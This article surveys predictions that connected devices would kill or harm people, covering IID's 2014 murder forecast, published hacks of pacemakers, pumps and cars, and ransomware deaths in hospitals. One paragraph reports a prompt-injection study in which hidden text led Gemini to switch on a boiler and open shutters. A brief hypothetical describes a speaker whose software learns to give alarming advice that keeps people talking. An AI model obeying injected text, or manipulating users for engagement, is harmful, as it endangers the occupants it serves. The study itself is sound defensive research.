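# Predictions that everyday connected devices will become hostile to humans

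## What it means for a connected device to be hostile

In December 2012, IID, a computer-security company in Tacoma, Washington, predicted in the press release *Ubiquitous Internet Connections Will Allow Death By Device...* that criminals would commit murder through internet-connected devices by 2014. Security firms, police agencies, futurists and AI researchers have made related forecasts, most of them since the early 2010s. They expect everyday networked objects to endanger the people around them, either because someone uses the objects to harm those people or because the machines act on their own.

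IID offered examples (a pacemaker, a car, an IV drip) but no rule for judging whether its prediction had come true. The deadline was also unclear. *Murder By Internet?*, a short item from the Utah broadcaster KSL, took it to mean before 2014, while *Security Firm Predicts "Murder By Internet-Connected Devices"*, by Curseyoukhan, a contributor to the technology site Slashdot, took it to mean during 2014. It is harder to say whether a death would count if the killer was a nurse who already had the drip's password, or if the drip stopped because of a bad software update. That depends on what the device can physically do and on whose purpose it served at the time.

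### How a connected device works

A connected device is an everyday object with a computer and a network link. The Internet of Things (IoT) is the set of all such devices and the services that run them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidelines for government and industry, uses a stricter definition. Its *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026) requires at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A sensor turns some feature of the physical world into data. An actuator turns a command into a physical change. The examples of actuation in *Considerations for Managing Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks* (Boeckl, Fagan and colleagues, 2019) include heating coils, electronic door locks and the delivery of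 electric shocks to the heart.

NIST's Jeffrey Voas reduced the Internet of Things to four functions: sensing, computing, communication and actuation (FCW, *NIST takes a stab at defining IoT*, 2016). A thermostat performs all four. Its sensor measures 17 degrees, and its software compares this with a target of 20 and closes a switch that starts the boiler. It also reports the temperature to the manufacturer's server over the network. When the owner picks a new target on a phone, the app typically sends it to that server, which passes it on to the thermostat. Anyone who controls the server or the owner's account can therefore control the heating, and the command itself does not show who is holding the phone.

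The manufacturer can replace a device's software remotely years after the sale, usually to repair flaws, so the buyer cannot know on the day of purchase everything the device will later do. Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission use the term "hazardization" for the process in which a product that was safe when sold becomes dangerous. In their *Status Report on the Internet of Things (IoT) and Consumer Product Safety* (2019), they trace it to malicious hacking, defective third-party software, defective manufacturer updates and the consumer's own modifications. Updates can be risky even when the code is sound. Boeckl and colleagues point out that automatic patching is normally good practice on office computers, but on a device with an actuator it could interrupt a critical service and put people in danger.

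### What the actuator and the cut-out allow

A device's actuators, the parts that act on the physical world, limit how much direct physical harm it can do. For example, a connected camera with no moving parts can spy on a household but cannot burn the house down. An independent safety cut-out, which stops a device without relying on its software, can reduce the maximum harm.

CPSC staff list space heaters among the products that could create a fire or carbon monoxide hazard if someone turns them on remotely. Electric heaters commonly have a thermal cut-out, a switch in the coil's circuit that opens when the heater gets too hot. Heat alone operates the switch, so no network command can hold it closed. An intruder could still run the heater all night next to a curtain, and the cut-out would make a fire less likely but not impossible. In the staff's example of a gas range, the protection is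 not independent, because the temperature limit is set in software and a faulty update disables it.

A connected lock has a motor that moves a bolt, so the most it can do directly is let someone in or shut someone in. Many household locks also have an inside knob that moves the bolt by hand, so an able-bodied adult can still get out. The knob cannot prevent remote unlocking, but unlocking a door leads to injury only if someone then comes in and causes it.

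The insulin pump is the most dangerous of the three. A small motor pushes insulin from a reservoir through a thin tube under the skin. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to kill, and since the reservoir commonly holds several days' supply, the pump can deliver a lethal amount without any part breaking. A separate circuit could limit the dose, but a limit set in the same software that accepts remote commands is only as reliable as that software's security. A wearer who is awake and notices the problem can pull the tube out.

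Most cut-outs protect people by stopping the machine, which doesn't help when stopping it causes the harm. CPSC staff imagine a connected heating system in an elderly person's home that shuts down on a bitterly cold day after someone hacks the software. IID's IV drip is the same kind of case. These devices have to keep running to be safe, which is much harder to guarantee with a simple switch, so they need a backup, such as a second heater or a nurse who checks the drip.

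### Whose aim the behaviour serves

From here on, a hostile device means one whose behaviour serves an aim that conflicts with the interests of the person it affects. That aim must belong to someone, such as a burglar, a husband or a manufacturer, or, in some predictions, to the software itself. A device is not hostile merely because it can hurt someone, as a kitchen knife can.

One of two obvious alternatives to this definition is to classify by the hazard and ignore the aim. The CPSC has done this. An earlier wording of its concept, which appears in National Law Review's *cpsc takes dip iot regulatory pool*, put "malicious, incorrect, or careless changes to operational code" into a single category. This is sensible for a safety agency, since a burn needs the same treatment whoever caused it. It is less useful for judging forecasts, because a forecast of malice could be right while a forecast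 of carelessness was wrong, or the reverse, since the first depends on what people want and the second on engineering.

The other alternative is to call a device hostile when somebody controls it without authorisation. This definition should be rejected because, as Boeckl and colleagues observe, fully authorised changes can also restrict people: automated locks could limit access to rooms with people inside, and lighting or temperature could influence how people move around a building.

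Whether harm is intended also matters in practice, because it affects what happens after a repair. Correcting a fault removes that cause of harm, but an attacker who has been blocked may look for another way in, as might a machine that was really pursuing a goal.

In these predictions, a route to harm is the chain of causes that leads a device to hurt someone. The predictions include five such routes.

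| Route to harm | Whose aim | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker aiming at one person | An outsider with a chosen victim | The outsider breaks into a device whose actuator can hurt that person |
| An attack on many homes | An outsider who seldom knows the victims | One weakness, repeated across many devices, opens them all |
| Someone with authorised access | A partner, landlord, employer, manufacturer or government | The person or body uses a valid account or a legal power, with no break-in |
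| A fault | Nobody's | A design, sensor, update or piece of software goes wrong |
| The machine's own goal | The software's | The system selects a harmful action because it helps with something the system is pursuing |

The list includes faults because people often describe them as hostility, although they are not hostile by this definition. Every thermostat has a target, but the owner chose it, and if a broken sensor makes the thermostat overheat the bedroom, that is a fault. The last route, a machine pursuing its own goal, requires a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on an objective, and for which causing or risking harm is part of achieving that objective. One way to tell the two apart is to see whether the device tries to work around an obstacle. A thermostat with a broken sensor does not look for another source of heat when someone disconnects the boiler.

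### Three hard cases

Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* describes hijacked vacuums that shouted racial slurs at their American owners. The vacuums were hostile devices, and the hostile aim was the intruders'. The vacuums could do little physical harm, so the case also shows that hostility and severity vary separately. It is harder to tell whether the intruders were targeting particular owners or a type of vacuum. Similar reports from other cities within days suggest that they targeted the type and took whichever owners they found, but a family that hears a voice screaming abuse in its living room could easily feel singled out and would have no way to tell from its own case alone.

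A thermostat that a former partner changes from across town is a harder case, because nothing in the device has failed. The account is still valid, perhaps because nobody closed it when the couple separated, and the thermostat follows the account holder's commands. It is hostile to the person shivering in the house but not to the account holder, so hostility has to be a relation between a device and a particular person. The former partner's aim also matters. If they turned the heating down believing the house was empty, the device is not hostile, even though the occupant is just as cold. Only the circumstances could show what the aim was, for instance whether the changes continued after the occupant complained.

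The third case is a smart speaker that gives dangerous advice by mistake. A speaker has little ability to act physically; NIST counts loudspeakers among the interfaces through which devices communicate with people, and the advice can injure someone only if the listener acts on it. CPSC staff discuss a similar case, in which a defective update causes a GPS watch to lead its wearer into a hazardous area, and they class the resulting fall as an injury the device facilitates without directly causing. Both cases are faults, because nobody wanted the wearer to fall or the listener to follow bad advice. But the speaker could give exactly the same advice for other reasons, and nobody could tell which from a recording of the conversation alone. If a stranger had planted the advice on a web page the speaker draws its answers from, the aim would be the stranger's. If the speaker's software had learned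 that alarming advice keeps people talking, and gave it for that reason, the case would start to resemble a machine's own goal.

### Why headlines merge the routes

Accounts of hacked devices describe the device as the one acting because it is what the victim sees and hears. Digital Trends' *hackers take control of robovacs and use them to yell slurs* opens with the idea that the machines "might one day rise against us", then says the culprit is probably a bored teenager. A machine uprising and a person hijacking a device are different routes to hostility, and the hijacking is not evidence for the uprising. Pearl (2017), in the Vice article *How Scared Should I Be of the Internet of Things?*, asks under the title whether the robot uprising will start in the kitchen, then describes the IoT of the time as a collection of Wi-Fi appliances.

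More sober sources can also attribute a person's actions to a device. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a monitor of AI incidents, whose contents it does not treat as its official view. One entry, *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (OECD, 2025), classifies the vacuum as an AI-driven system because it navigates by itself and has a voice, and records the insults as harm that the system produced, although they came from a person. Such mistakes are easy to make because many connected devices are what Boeckl and colleagues call "black boxes", with little or no visibility into their state or the outside systems they contact.

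The most influential image behind these predictions may be the world-sized robot in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, a February 2016 essay by the American security technologist Bruce Schneier. He compared sensors to eyes and ears, actuators to hands and feet, and the software between them to a brain, and concluded that the Internet now "senses, thinks, and acts". The comparison describes the parts accurately, but it can lead readers to look for a mind, and Schneier himself did not think there was one. He expected a mostly benign robot, with large parts controlled by companies and governments and small parts by ordinary people. He thought harm would come chiefly from the people it empowered, including criminals and totalitarian governments. He also expected growing autonomy, and behaviour that nobody could predict because it would arise from "millions of tiny goals"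 and billions of interactions. Such behaviour is closer to a fault in a very large system than to a plan. His forecast cannot be checked, because he named no particular harm and no date when it would happen.

Eight years earlier, the US government had paid for a more specific list. The National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008) covered six technologies that might strengthen or weaken the United States by 2025, which analysts at a contractor, SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, had picked from 102 candidates. The report's cover disclaims any official position. The analysts expected that internet nodes might sit in food packages, furniture and paper documents by 2025, and they worried that the country might be unable to keep "criminals and mischief makers", or its enemies, out of networks of remotely controlled objects. Manufacturers might also ship everyday goods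 with malicious software already inside, which is closer to authorised access than to a break-in. Separate networks might interact in unexpected and counterproductive ways as they joined up, which would be a fault. The chapter on the IoT does not describe any murders or any machines with purposes of their own.

The analysts described four scenarios that differed in how fast the IoT developed and how far it spread. The gravest risks were in "Ambient Interaction", where the IoT developed quickly and reached ordinary households, and malicious software made everyday devices "fail or spy". In "Connected Niches", the devices stayed mostly in workplaces and military operations. In "Slowly But Surely", they became pervasive only around 2035, when they would be too complex for casual mischief-makers to exploit but not for determined enemies. The analysts considered "Ambient Interaction" plausible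 enough to deserve attention but gave no probabilities, so the scenarios cannot be scored for accuracy. They are still easier to compare with events than most later warnings because they specify who does the harm and how.

The distinction matters because evidence for one route is weak evidence for another. A laboratory demonstration can show that a skilled attacker could send a fatal command to an implant, but it takes a police or coroner's finding to show that somebody did. Counts of hijacked devices measure attacks on many homes, but hijackers often use the devices to flood other people's websites with traffic, which may not harm the owners at all. Security tests will not detect abuse through a valid account, because there is no flaw to find, so researchers have to go to victims, account logs and court records. Recalls and injury reports are the natural place to look for faults. To show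 that harm comes from a machine's own goal, researchers have to change the system's objective or block its usual means and see whether the harmful behaviour changes accordingly.

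## Predictions that attackers would kill through a hacked device

IID chose 2014 for its murder forecast partly to stand out from competitors, who were making predictions for 2013. "Anybody can do 2013 predictions," Paul Ferguson, IID's vice president of threat intelligence, said in Route Fifty's *Coming in 2014* (2012). In IID's press release, the firm's president, Rod Rasmussen, argued that so many devices were online that killing someone remotely had become "relatively simple, at least from a technical perspective". He also argued that police would be much less likely to catch the killer, and that people had always ended up using any new way to kill.

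Ferguson was more cautious than the press release, which mentioned only murder. He told Route Fifty that the most likely scenario was an accident, in which malicious software released for some other purpose would kill patients. He did not rule out deliberate killing. He also pointed to a recent case in Britain, where a disrupted admissions system had forced an emergency department to send patients elsewhere.

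### From a press release to a police warning

Some readers were sceptical from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *Murder by Internet devices predicted in 2014* ended with an editor's note recommending an earlier story called "A cyber terrorist ate my hamster". In early January 2013, Curseyoukhan reported on Slashdot that a blogger at CIO, a trade magazine for IT managers, had offered to bet IID $10,000 that its prediction was wrong. It is unclear whether IID replied. A bet would have been useful whoever won, because both sides would have had to agree on a deadline and on what counted as murder by device.

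IID repeated the prediction a year later. On the last day of 2013, *Cyber-Attackers to Focus on Internet of Things in 2014* (Lemos, 2013) reported that the firm expected the first such murder in the coming year, so IID could not have thought that one had already happened. ITPro's *First IoT-mediated murder could occur in 2014, experts warn* quotes IID as predicting the first "public case of murder", along with hackers who would flood a house with gas from its oven and ignite it. The oven is a weaker example than the previous year's pacemaker because many gas ovens have an independent valve that closes when there is no flame.

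Europol, the European Union's police agency, published its yearly survey of online crime on 29 September 2014, according to CR International's *EUROPOL, iOCTA 2014, 29 September 2014* (2014). One sentence in the survey caught the attention of the press. Europol's *The Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (iOCTA) 2014* (2014) says that "we can expect to see (more) targeted attacks on existing and emerging infrastructures", which might involve blackmail and extortion, data theft, "physical injury and possible death", and new types of botnets (large groups of hijacked devices under one controller). The sentence gives no date and does not mention murder. A footnote to the word "death" cites only an IID press release.

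Journalists also quoted some gloomier lines from an appendix by Europol's academic advisers, which called the spread of connected devices "inevitable" and said it offered criminals "a whole new attack vector". The advisers, who described themselves as "critical friends" of the agency, opened the appendix by warning that it was "risky to predict far ahead". They also wrote that despite "many scare stories" they had yet to see tangible evidence of wide-scale cybercrime involving critical infrastructure. The Independent's *Cyber crime* quoted the gloomier lines without these caveats.

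The Independent's headline credited the forecast to a US firm, but other coverage was less careful. domain-b's *Europol warns of online murder by 2015* (2014) attributed it to Europol in its title, and BetaNews' *The Internet of Things will kill someone before 2015* said that a Europol report expected the death before the end of the year. The futurist Richard Yonck, in Scientific American's *Facing Up to Online Murder and Other Cybercrimes*, also treated the forecast as part of the Europol report. IBTimes UK's *First 'Cyber Murder' an Inevitability, Warn Experts* wrongly attributed the report to Interpol before quoting from Europol's text. Europol had cited the firm, so there was only one forecast, and the new coverage added no evidence for it. A reader of several of these stories could easily have thought that the firm and the police had reached the same conclusion separately.

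In October 2014 Rasmussen told The Independent that if the murder did not happen that year, it would probably happen within the next few years. He also said that "death by internet" was already a reality, because online extortion and blackmail had driven people to suicide. Those suicides did not involve hacked pacemakers, cars or IV drips, so counting them would have replaced his failed forecast with a different one that had already come true.

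Forecasters often get the direction right and the timing wrong, so the argument for allowing a few more years deserves consideration. In IID's 2012 release, Rasmussen also predicted that Congress would pass a law "in the coming months" protecting companies that share information about attacks. President Obama signed one on 18 December 2015, exactly three years after the release. But a bill of that kind was already before Congress in 2012, and companies were lobbying for it. No similar pressure was making a first murder by device more likely, and "a few years" from 2014 can hardly mean later than about 2019.

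Other security executives gave no date, so nobody can ever show that their forecasts are wrong. Jeff Williams of Contrast Security was certain that "the Internet of Things will kill someone", according to CIO's *Coming soon* (2014), but he didn't know how, or with what device. Rashmi Knowles of the security company RSA asked only when the first murder would come. The companies making these forecasts also sold protection against the threat, which is a reason to want more than their word, though it doesn't make the forecasts false. CircleID's *A Cynic's View of 2015 Security Predictions* (2015) described carefully managed fear as a mainstay of the security business, and summed up most vendors' forecasts as "There'll be more of them and they'll be more sophisticated than last year."

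### The argument, premise by premise

Rasmussen's reasoning can be set out as four premises:

1. Outsiders can take control of many connected devices.
2. Some of those devices can kill.
3. Someone who wants a particular person dead will choose to do it this way.
4. Remote killing is hard to trace.

The fourth premise mainly supports the third, since the main reason a murderer might choose a hacked device is the low risk of arrest. A forecast with a date also needs an estimate of how often people will attempt such a murder and how often they will succeed, and IID gave neither.

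IID's forecast could come true even if murder by hacked device were extremely rare. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that there were about 437,000 homicides worldwide in 2012, so if one killer in 100,000 used a connected device, there would be about four such murders a year. The large number of homicides also makes the long wait for a case more significant. At the 2012 rate, there have been around five million homicides since the start of 2014. Either very few killers found the method attractive, or the police missed the murders in which it was used.

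### Devices that outsiders can control and that can kill

The first two premises are true of some devices, and the evidence for this was already good when IID made its forecast. Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (*Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, 2008) tested one model of implantable defibrillator, a device that monitors the heart and shocks it when the rhythm becomes dangerous. They worked on a device in a laboratory, not in a patient, and were able to read private medical data from it, change its settings, switch off its treatment and make it deliver a shock of a kind that can cause a fatal rhythm. They had tested it only from a few centimetres away, and they knew of no such attack on a patient.

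Researchers hacked insulin pumps next. In 2011 the security researcher Jerome Radcliffe, who has diabetes, showed that he could interfere with his own pump. Later that year Barnaby Jack, a New Zealand hacker already famous for making cash machines dispense money, took control of a pump from up to 300 feet away and could make it release its insulin. In October 2012, two months before IID's press release, he made a heart device of the kind implanted in patients deliver an 830-volt shock on command at a demonstration in Melbourne. He died in July 2013, shortly before he was due to present more of this work at a conference in Las Vegas.

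In response to the findings, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States in 2017 and warned patients about certain Medtronic insulin pumps in 2019. Both times, it said it knew of no patient whom an attacker had harmed. The pacemaker update carried its own risk, because 0.003 per cent of devices had stopped working completely during the manufacturer's earlier updates. At that rate, about 14 of the 465,000 pacemakers would fail. Doctors had to weigh the chance of failure against the chance of an attack.

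In the best-known demonstration on a car, in July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from a house miles away while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, drove it on a motorway near St Louis. Greenberg had agreed to the test but didn't know what they would do. The car lost power in traffic with a lorry approaching from behind. Afterwards, in an empty lot, the researchers disabled the brakes at low speed, and the Jeep slid into a ditch. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days. The company said it knew of no injuries and that the hack had required extensive technical knowledge, long physical access to a vehicle and a lot of time to write the software.

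The company had an obvious interest in making the attack sound difficult, but its point about effort is reasonable. Researchers can buy the device, spend months on it and retry after each failure. A murderer would have to succeed on a device that somebody else owns and is using, and a failed attempt could warn the victim. But the demonstrations might understate the danger, since intelligence agencies have larger budgets and do not present their results at conferences. The hard work researchers did on the Jeep also applied to a very large number of cars with the same weakness, which matters more for attacks on many people than for the murder of one.

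AI assistants have since given outsiders another way to reach devices in the home. In prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a message or document, and an AI assistant treats it as an instruction. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini assistant in a Tel Aviv flat. The hidden text led the assistant to turn off the lights, open the shutters and switch on the boiler. The researchers told Google about the problem before publishing, and Google said it had added protections and seen no malicious use of the technique.

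This experiment strengthens the first premise, because the attackers did not need to break into the lights, shutters or boiler. Those devices took commands from an assistant that had the owner's permission to control them. The experiment adds little support for the second premise, because lights and shutters can hardly kill anyone directly and a domestic boiler normally has an independent cut-out. An assistant with access to an insulin pump or a car would be far more dangerous.

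The typical connected device is still an implausible murder weapon, because most of the devices in an ordinary home, such as televisions and speakers, can do little physical damage. Manufacturers often treated security as an afterthought, and the vulnerability-management firm Rapid7 told Lemos that researchers kept finding flaws and that manufacturers rarely fixed them well. But a killer needs a device that is dangerous as well as vulnerable, and the intended victim has to be the person who depends on it.

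### Why a murderer would choose this method

Most people who decide to kill someone have simpler means available, such as a knife, a gun, poison or a car. These require no research into software and work on victims who do not have diabetes or a heart condition. Even a killer with the right skills might worry that the owner of an insulin pump would notice the attack and pull out the tube, or that the manufacturer would update the software before the attack. Police also find that many murderers know their victims well, and a husband who lives with his wife could tamper with her insulin without hacking anything.

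CIO raised what is probably the best reply to this kind of scepticism. In the early days of the web, security experts imagined enormous thefts of personal and financial data, which later happened. Williams thought that connected devices were as easy to attack as web applications had been ten years earlier. But a data thief can copy millions of records in one attack and sell them, or try again elsewhere if the attack fails. Murder usually produces no income, so far fewer criminals had a reason to commit it, even though weak security made it possible too.

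Knowles suggested that criminals might hack into medical devices to blackmail the patients. A blackmailer can't collect from a dead victim, though killing one patient might frighten others into paying. Money is a more believable motive than most, but a gang can get a ransom from a company or a hospital without threatening to kill anyone, and with much less police attention.

The method makes most sense against someone a killer cannot easily approach. Dick Cheney, the former US vice-president, had bodyguards and an implanted defibrillator, and Scientific American reports that he had its wireless function disabled in 2007 in case an assassin tried to exploit it. The television series Homeland later used the idea, and Cheney said in an interview that he found the plot credible. His precaution was sensible even if an attack was very unlikely, because he was a valuable target and lost little by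 switching the function off. His case supports a forecast about political assassination, probably by a state, which is narrower than IID's forecast about criminals.

Europol's analysts gave some support to the premise about tracing, as they expected connected devices to make it harder to work out who had committed a crime. Some small devices might hold very little usable data, and getting evidence from servers abroad would often require help from other countries. The analysts added that online criminals were already good at hiding their identities and the money they moved.

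Online criminals are hard to catch largely because they are so distant from their victims. A fraudster in one country who robs thousands of strangers in another has no personal link to any of them. Detectives investigating a murder usually start by looking for people in the victim's life who were angry or jealous or stood to inherit. A killer with such a motive would still be a suspect if the weapon were a hacked device, and detectives could examine the suspect's computers as well as the device. Data from connected devices can also help detectives. Richard Dabate of Connecticut told police that an intruder had shot his wife in December 2015, but her fitness tracker had recorded her moving around for about an hour after the time he gave. A jury convicted him of murder in 2022.

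If remote killing is as hard to trace as IID suggested, police will often record the death as a heart attack or an accident, and nobody will learn that the forecast was right. But the December 2013 version predicted a "public case of murder" within a year, which requires somebody to discover what happened. Rasmussen's confidence that killers would escape detection should therefore have made him less confident in that prediction.

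### The search for a confirmed case

The Independent wrote in October 2014 that there had been no proven murders of this kind. In the twelve years since, no court, coroner or police force appears to have publicly concluded that somebody deliberately killed a chosen victim by hacking a connected device.

People have suggested that some deaths were murders carried out through a hacked device. HotHardware's *Europol Warns The IoT Could Enable 'Online Murder' By Year's End* mentions conspiracy theories about Michael Hastings, an American journalist who died when his car crashed at high speed in Los Angeles in June 2013. If those theories were correct, the first such murder happened earlier than IID forecast. The Los Angeles County coroner ruled the death an accident, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone interfered with the car.

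In Scientific American, Yonck asked whether online murder might already have happened unnoticed, since a power cut caused by hackers would probably kill at least one of the millions of people it affected. Such deaths are plausible, but they would not be murder as IID described it, because the attacker would have no particular victim in mind. The attacks in Lebanon in September 2024 come closer to that description. Israel killed dozens of people and injured thousands by remotely detonating pagers and walkie-talkies that they carried every day. However, it had arranged for explosives to be hidden inside the devices before members of Hezbollah received them. This was closer to planting bombs than to hacking, because an unmodified pager contains nothing that can kill.

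The absence of a confirmed murder is fairly good evidence that the method is rare, but not that it has never been used. A pathologist examining an elderly patient with a long history of heart disease may have no reason to read the pacemaker's memory, and some devices would not have kept a useful record. A careful attacker might be particularly likely to go unnoticed. Still, if many people were trying this, failed attempts, boasts, informers and arrests would normally bring at least some cases to light.

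### Gartner's forecast for industrial plant

Gartner (2021), an American firm that advises businesses on technology, predicted in July 2021 that by 2025 attackers would have weaponised operational technology "to successfully harm or kill humans". Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls equipment and industrial processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks. Gartner also expected the financial impact of fatal attacks on cyber-physical systems, a broader category of machines that software controls, to exceed $50 billion by 2023, and most chief executives to be personally liable for such incidents.

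Wam Voster, the analyst responsible for Gartner's argument, explained in SearchSecurity's *Gartner* that factories had once kept their machinery completely separate from office computers. Managers now wanted live production figures, and sensors in a storage vessel could order new supplies automatically when it ran low. Each connection made the business more efficient but gave attackers another possible way in. Even physical separation did not always keep malicious software out. Voster mentioned that in 2008 astronauts had brought software written to steal online game passwords aboard the International Space Station on a USB stick.

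Gartner said attackers had moved on from stopping a plant to interfering with its processes in ways that could injure people. There was a good precedent in 2017, when a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly and investigators found malicious software, later known as Triton, in the system meant to stop the plant if conditions became dangerous. An attacker who controls that system can keep it from stopping the plant in an emergency. Nobody was hurt, because the intrusion triggered a shutdown instead of preventing one.

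The two examples from 2021 in SearchSecurity were weaker. In May, Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline as a precaution after criminals encrypted data on its business computers. In February, somebody apparently raised the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million at a waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida. An operator noticed and changed it back before the water was affected. Officials first described this as an attack, but in 2023 a former city manager said it had probably been an employee's mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion.

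Industrial plant differs from household devices in how much harm an attacker could do and how well it is protected. A refinery contains enough pressure, heat and poison to kill many people at once, while a thermostat controls one boiler. But a plant usually has engineers on duty, independent safety systems and staff who watch for trouble, and most homes have none of these. The likely attackers differ too. Gartner listed their motives as actual harm, commercial vandalism and damage to a company's reputation, and a jealous former partner would have little interest in the last two. Gartner's main forecast could therefore have come true without an attack on any household device or pacemaker. When Gartner (2021) restated the forecast that December, it referred to critical infrastructure, which is even less like a household device.

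The part about killing does not seem to have come true. By the end of 2025, no case of attackers killing someone by taking control of industrial equipment had been publicly confirmed. The forecast as a whole is harder to judge because it said "harm or kill". In January 2024, an attack on the heating system in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 blocks of flats without heat for about two days in freezing weather. Gartner could reasonably count that as harm to people, but a reader who had expected explosions and casualties could just as reasonably disagree.

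The $50 billion figure is easier to assess because it covered only attacks that killed people. No such deaths had been confirmed by 2023, so there were no confirmed costs either. The figure was also very large. The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people and caused one of the worst oil spills in history, cost BP around $65 billion. Gartner was predicting costs approaching that amount within about two years, without counting the value of the lives lost, and did not explain in its press release how it had arrived at the figure.

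### Deaths during attacks on hospitals

The events closest to these forecasts have happened in hospitals, and they look more like the accidental deaths Ferguson predicted than the murders Rasmussen predicted. Ransomware, software that makes a victim's files unusable until the victim pays, caused each of them. In 2014, The Independent had already mentioned reports that malicious software had slowed down monitors for high-risk pregnancies. The later attacks disabled records, laboratories and displays, so staff had to work more slowly or with less information, even though nobody had to send a lethal command to a device.

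In September 2020 ransomware struck the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, which stopped accepting emergency patients. An ambulance crew had to take a 78-year-old woman with a life-threatening aneurysm to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away. Her treatment began about an hour late, and she died. Many early reports called her the first person to die because of ransomware. The ransom note was addressed to the university, not the hospital, and the attackers handed over the key to unlock the files when police told them they were endangering patients. Prosecutors in Cologne investigated the attackers for negligent homicide. After about two months they concluded that they could not prove the delay had caused her death, because she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

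The Alabama case involved a device used more directly in the patient's care. Teiranni Kidd gave birth at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile in July 2019, during a ransomware attack on the hospital. Her daughter was born with the umbilical cord around her neck, suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. Kidd's lawsuit alleged that the attack had cut off the display at the nurses' station that normally showed the baby's heart rate, and that the hospital had not told her about the problem. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the obstetrician had texted that the outcome was preventable. The hospital denied wrongdoing. No court is known to have ruled that the attack caused the death, so the case is evidence only that an attack could plausibly lead to one.

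In June 2024 a criminal group attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for several large London hospitals, and doctors had to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. A year later King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation identified several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. This finding does not establish that the patient would otherwise have lived, but it is the clearest official link of the three between an attack and a death.

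All three attacks came from outsiders who wanted money and probably knew nothing about the patients who died. The attackers risked other people's lives, but they did not choose the victims and gained nothing from the deaths. The attacks are therefore poor evidence for a forecast of targeted murder. They do fit Route Fifty's account of Ferguson's thinking quite well, including his example of an emergency department that had to send patients elsewhere.

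Single cases are also a bad way to count such deaths, because very ill people often die in hospital and nobody can check whether a particular patient would have survived without the attack. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) compared patient outcomes at American hospitals during ransomware attacks with outcomes at other times and at hospitals that were not attacked. They estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate depends on the comparison hospitals being a fair guide to what would have happened without the attacks, and it leaves out younger patients with other insurance. It also doesn't identify which patients died because of an attack, so a family or a prosecutor would still have to prove the cause in each case.

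## Predictions of attacks on many homes at once

Several forecasters have predicted attacks on many homes at once. Ransomware gangs generally have to break into hospitals one at a time, but someone who finds a flaw in a popular thermostat might reach every house that has one. These predictions don't rely on the weakest part of IID's argument, because the attacker doesn't have to want any particular person dead or know who lives in the houses.

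### How one flaw reaches every unit

A class break is a single flaw that opens every device of the same type. The idea is central to Schneier's 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door. In 2012 the security researcher Cody Brocious showed that a cheap homemade gadget could open a model of electronic lock that hotels had fitted to millions of doors. Other people could copy the method without his skill, and thieves soon used it to rob hotel rooms in Texas. They still had to walk up to each door, but an attacker on a network can work remotely.

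A tiny chance of harm per device can add up across many homes. An attack that starts a fire in one house out of 10,000 would almost certainly fail to kill a chosen victim, but it could cause hundreds of fires if millions of homes have the device. Even devices too weak to hurt anyone alone can do damage together by sending internet traffic or drawing power at the same moment.

Uniformity also helps defenders, because one update can fix every unit if the manufacturer still issues updates. Schneier argued that cheap devices stay insecure because neither the maker nor the buyer pays for the damage the devices do to other people. He wanted governments to set security standards.

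### A state-sponsored attack in 2016

In BetaNews' *Prediction #7*, the American technology columnist Robert X. Cringely was sure that 2016 would bring at least one very serious breach of connected devices, "destroying property and possibly costing lives". He thought a state was more likely to be responsible than a group of amateurs.

Cringely modeled his prediction on Stuxnet, the malicious software that made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant spin until they broke. He wrote that the centrifuges had downloaded the doctored code over the internet, and he asked readers to imagine the same happening to a thermostat, baby monitor or car. But the plant was not connected to the internet, and investigators generally think the code got in on USB sticks. The attackers also had to know exactly what equipment the plant used. Stuxnet is good evidence that states will sabotage machinery through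 software, but it was so closely fitted to one plant that we can learn little from it about attacks on millions of homes.

The forecast was partly right. In October 2016 hijacked cameras and video recorders caused one of the biggest internet failures of the year, but nobody has confirmed any deaths or physical destruction from it. No outcome could have made the forecast's phrase "possibly costing lives" false. Three young Americans with no government behind them wrote the software. In December hackers cut off electricity to part of Kyiv for about an hour, and Western governments later blamed Russia. That attack went through the grid operator's own control systems, not through household devices.

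### Setting fire to every home

Mikko Hyppönen, then chief research officer of the Finnish security company F-Secure, looked ahead to 2038 in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 27 July 2017. Barth's SC Media article *Researcher* quotes him as worrying about attackers who make consumer devices fail physically, and about a war in which one side sets "fire to every home in the country" it is fighting. According to *Get Ready for the 2038 'Epocholypse' (and Worse)* (Kawamoto, 2017), he said "Technically, it can be done" and showed the audience one device in flames.

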